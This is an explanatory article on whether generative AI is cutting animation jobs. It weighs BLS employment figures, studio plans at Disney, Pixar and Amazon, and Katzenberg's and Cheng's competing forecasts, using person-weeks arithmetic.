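### What the employment figures show

Employment in American film and video production fell 36%, from 289,100 people in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). These figures cover the whole film business, so they are only a rough guide to jobs in animation.

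The Bureau attributes the decline partly to strikes. Judging by the monthly numbers, the strikes can't explain all of it, because more than 55,000 jobs had been lost by January 2023, months before the writers walked out. Some of those jobs came back in the spring.

AI video is an even less likely cause of most of the decline. About nine-tenths of the fall had already happened by May 2025, when Google released Veo 3 and employment was down to 193,400. Over the next nine months, employment fluctuated between about 185,000 and 200,000. This series shows no clear sign that video models were eliminating film jobs on a large scale by then, although the loss of a few thousand animation jobs could easily go unnoticed in it.

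More recent data are very weak evidence about animators' jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* shows the unemployment rate for people who last worked in those industries rising from 10.7% in September 2026 to 19.3% in October, but the number of jobs also rose slightly that month. The rate comes from a survey of households and the job count from a survey of employers. The jump covers only one month, and the industries employ cinema cashiers as well as film crews.

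The evidence on animators' jobs is mostly a forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of special effects artists and animators to show little or no change between 2025 and 2035. It predicts about 4,200 openings a year, nearly all of them to replace people who leave. This might reassure people already in the job, but it isn't very encouraging for those considering it.

People in animation describe a bleaker job market. Danny Lin, the president of The Animation Guild, lost a job as a story artist on a feature in the summer of 2025. Lin wrote in *See You at the Union Hall!* (2026) that many friends and colleagues had recently had to leave the field. The letter criticises the industry for putting shareholders first, but doesn't mention AI. In 2024 the director Mike Rianda collected anonymous accounts from animators who couldn't find work, and TheWrap's *Animation Anger* linked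 their trouble to studios sending jobs abroad.

Outsourcing makes the American figures harder to interpret, because a job that moves from Los Angeles to Vancouver disappears from them just as one taken over by a video model does.

In a 2024 survey by the polling firm HarrisX, 55% of entertainment workers expected AI to have a "major impact" on animators within two years, compared with 16% who expected this for makeup artists. Cartoon Brew reported the result from a 2025 study by the research company Luminate, without giving the number of people surveyed. The two years have now passed, but the prediction is nearly impossible to check because "major impact" could mean learning a new program or losing a career.

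The same study raises a worry about beginners. Junior artists have traditionally learned the trade on simpler work, such as drawing the frames between an animator's main poses, and AI is likely to take over this sort of task first. A studio could stop hiring juniors without laying anybody off, so no redundancy notice would record the lost jobs. The resulting shortage of experienced animators would only show up years later.

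### Disney's plans for AI

Disney is now trying to use AI much more widely. In September 2026 Karandeep Anand joined as chief technology officer from Character.AI, a chatbot company that Disney had once taken legal action against and that has since gone bankrupt. D'Amaro assigned him to standardise the AI systems that Disney's businesses use, according to Cheng (2026) in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*.

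Executives whose divisions had spent years refining their own software resented having to change it, and an insider told TheWrap that Anand had "made a bunch of enemies".

Anand arrived after the July layoffs, so his programme can't have caused them, though D'Amaro may already have had something similar in mind. Its effect on animators is unclear. A common system for marketing and accounts would barely affect them, but one that replaced part of an animation studio's own software could change their daily work, and would make it much easier for Disney to compare how many people each studio needs.

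Other companies are further along. Netflix used generative AI on nearly 300 titles in the first half of 2026, according to Cartoon Brew's *Mexican Animation Crisis; Netflix’s AI Surge; ‘Avatar’s’ Two Token Theaters* (2026). That shows the tools are in ordinary use, but a title could count whether AI was used for one background or half its shots.

### Did Katzenberg's forecast come true?

In 2023, Katzenberg predicted a 90% cut in labour within three years. That period ended in November 2026, and his forecast was far off at Pixar. A 90% cut would have reduced the old total to about 2,000 person-weeks, but the studio is planning for up to 16,500.

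*Hell Grind* easily beat his target if Higgsfield's numbers are right, but he was talking about films of the standard he used to make at DreamWorks, and no reviewer said it met that standard. The closest support from an animation company comes from Animaj, the studio behind the children's series *Pocoyo*, which claims that its AI models cut production time by 85%, with animators refining the result. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how much labour was saved, because a studio can also finish sooner by using more people.

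In Katzenberg's defence, big animated films take years, so anything in cinemas now began before the tools were much good, even by his own account. A studio starting a film today might manage with far fewer people. But Pixar set its new limit this year, for future films, and its managers evidently don't expect to save anything like 90%.

### Would smaller crews mean more jobs?

Amazon's Albert Cheng forecasts nearly the opposite. He accepts that AI will shrink crews, but says Amazon will make more shows, faster, so that "job totals are actually going to be bigger". Some productions in his programme had crews of more than 100, so he isn't predicting that one person will make a whole show.

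The number of jobs can rise while the amount of work falls. Suppose a show employs 200 people for 50 weeks, which is 10,000 person-weeks of work, and AI halves both the staff and the schedule. Three such shows would then employ 300 people but provide only 7,500 person-weeks of work.

| | One show without AI | Three shows with AI | Four shows with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on each show | 200 | 100 | 100 |
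| Weeks on each show | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Jobs | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Person-weeks of paid work | 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

With three shows, there are 50% more jobs but 25% less paid work. An animator would have to find two jobs a year instead of one, probably with a gap between them. Amazon would need to make four times as many shows to keep the amount of work the same.

If costs fell as far as Cheng hopes, four times as many would not be absurd. But he also says the aim is to make more shows with the same amount of money. If the total budget stays fixed, workers' total pay depends only on their share of it. Say Amazon spends $100 million on animation, $60 million of it on pay. If spending on computing and software cuts pay's share to 20%, workers will get $20 million in total, whether Amazon makes five shows or fifty. On *Hell Grind*, pay could not have been more than about 20% of the budget.

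More people could still have work under a fixed budget if each earned less, though Cheng probably doesn't want animators to draw that conclusion.

His forecast could come true if cheaper shows brought in enough new viewers for Amazon to spend more in total, or if AI reduced other costs without cutting pay. He also argues that AI could bring productions back to Los Angeles soundstages from places like London. That might well help Californians, but it would only move jobs within the industry. He wants California to extend its production incentives to films made with AI, which gives him a reason to talk about employment.

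### The data that would settle it

News of layoffs doesn't show whether Katzenberg or Cheng is right, since both expect smaller crews but differ on the total. To test Katzenberg's forecast, studios would need to publish the person-weeks spent on comparable films, similar in length and ambition, from before and after they adopted AI, including work by overseas contractors. Pixar clearly keeps such figures, because it has set a limit on them.

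Testing Cheng's claim would require a yearly industry-wide count of how many different people worked in animation, for how many weeks and for how much money. He would be right if the total weeks and the typical person's annual earnings both rose while crews shrank. A rise in the number of credits alone wouldn't be enough. The figures should also separate juniors from experienced staff, or a collapse in junior hiring could go unnoticed for years.

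Much of this information probably already exists in studio payrolls and in the records of the unions' health and pension plans, which depend on hours worked. Amazon could start by publishing how many people made the two animated series still in Cheng's programme, how long they worked, and how many people and how much time a similar series took before.
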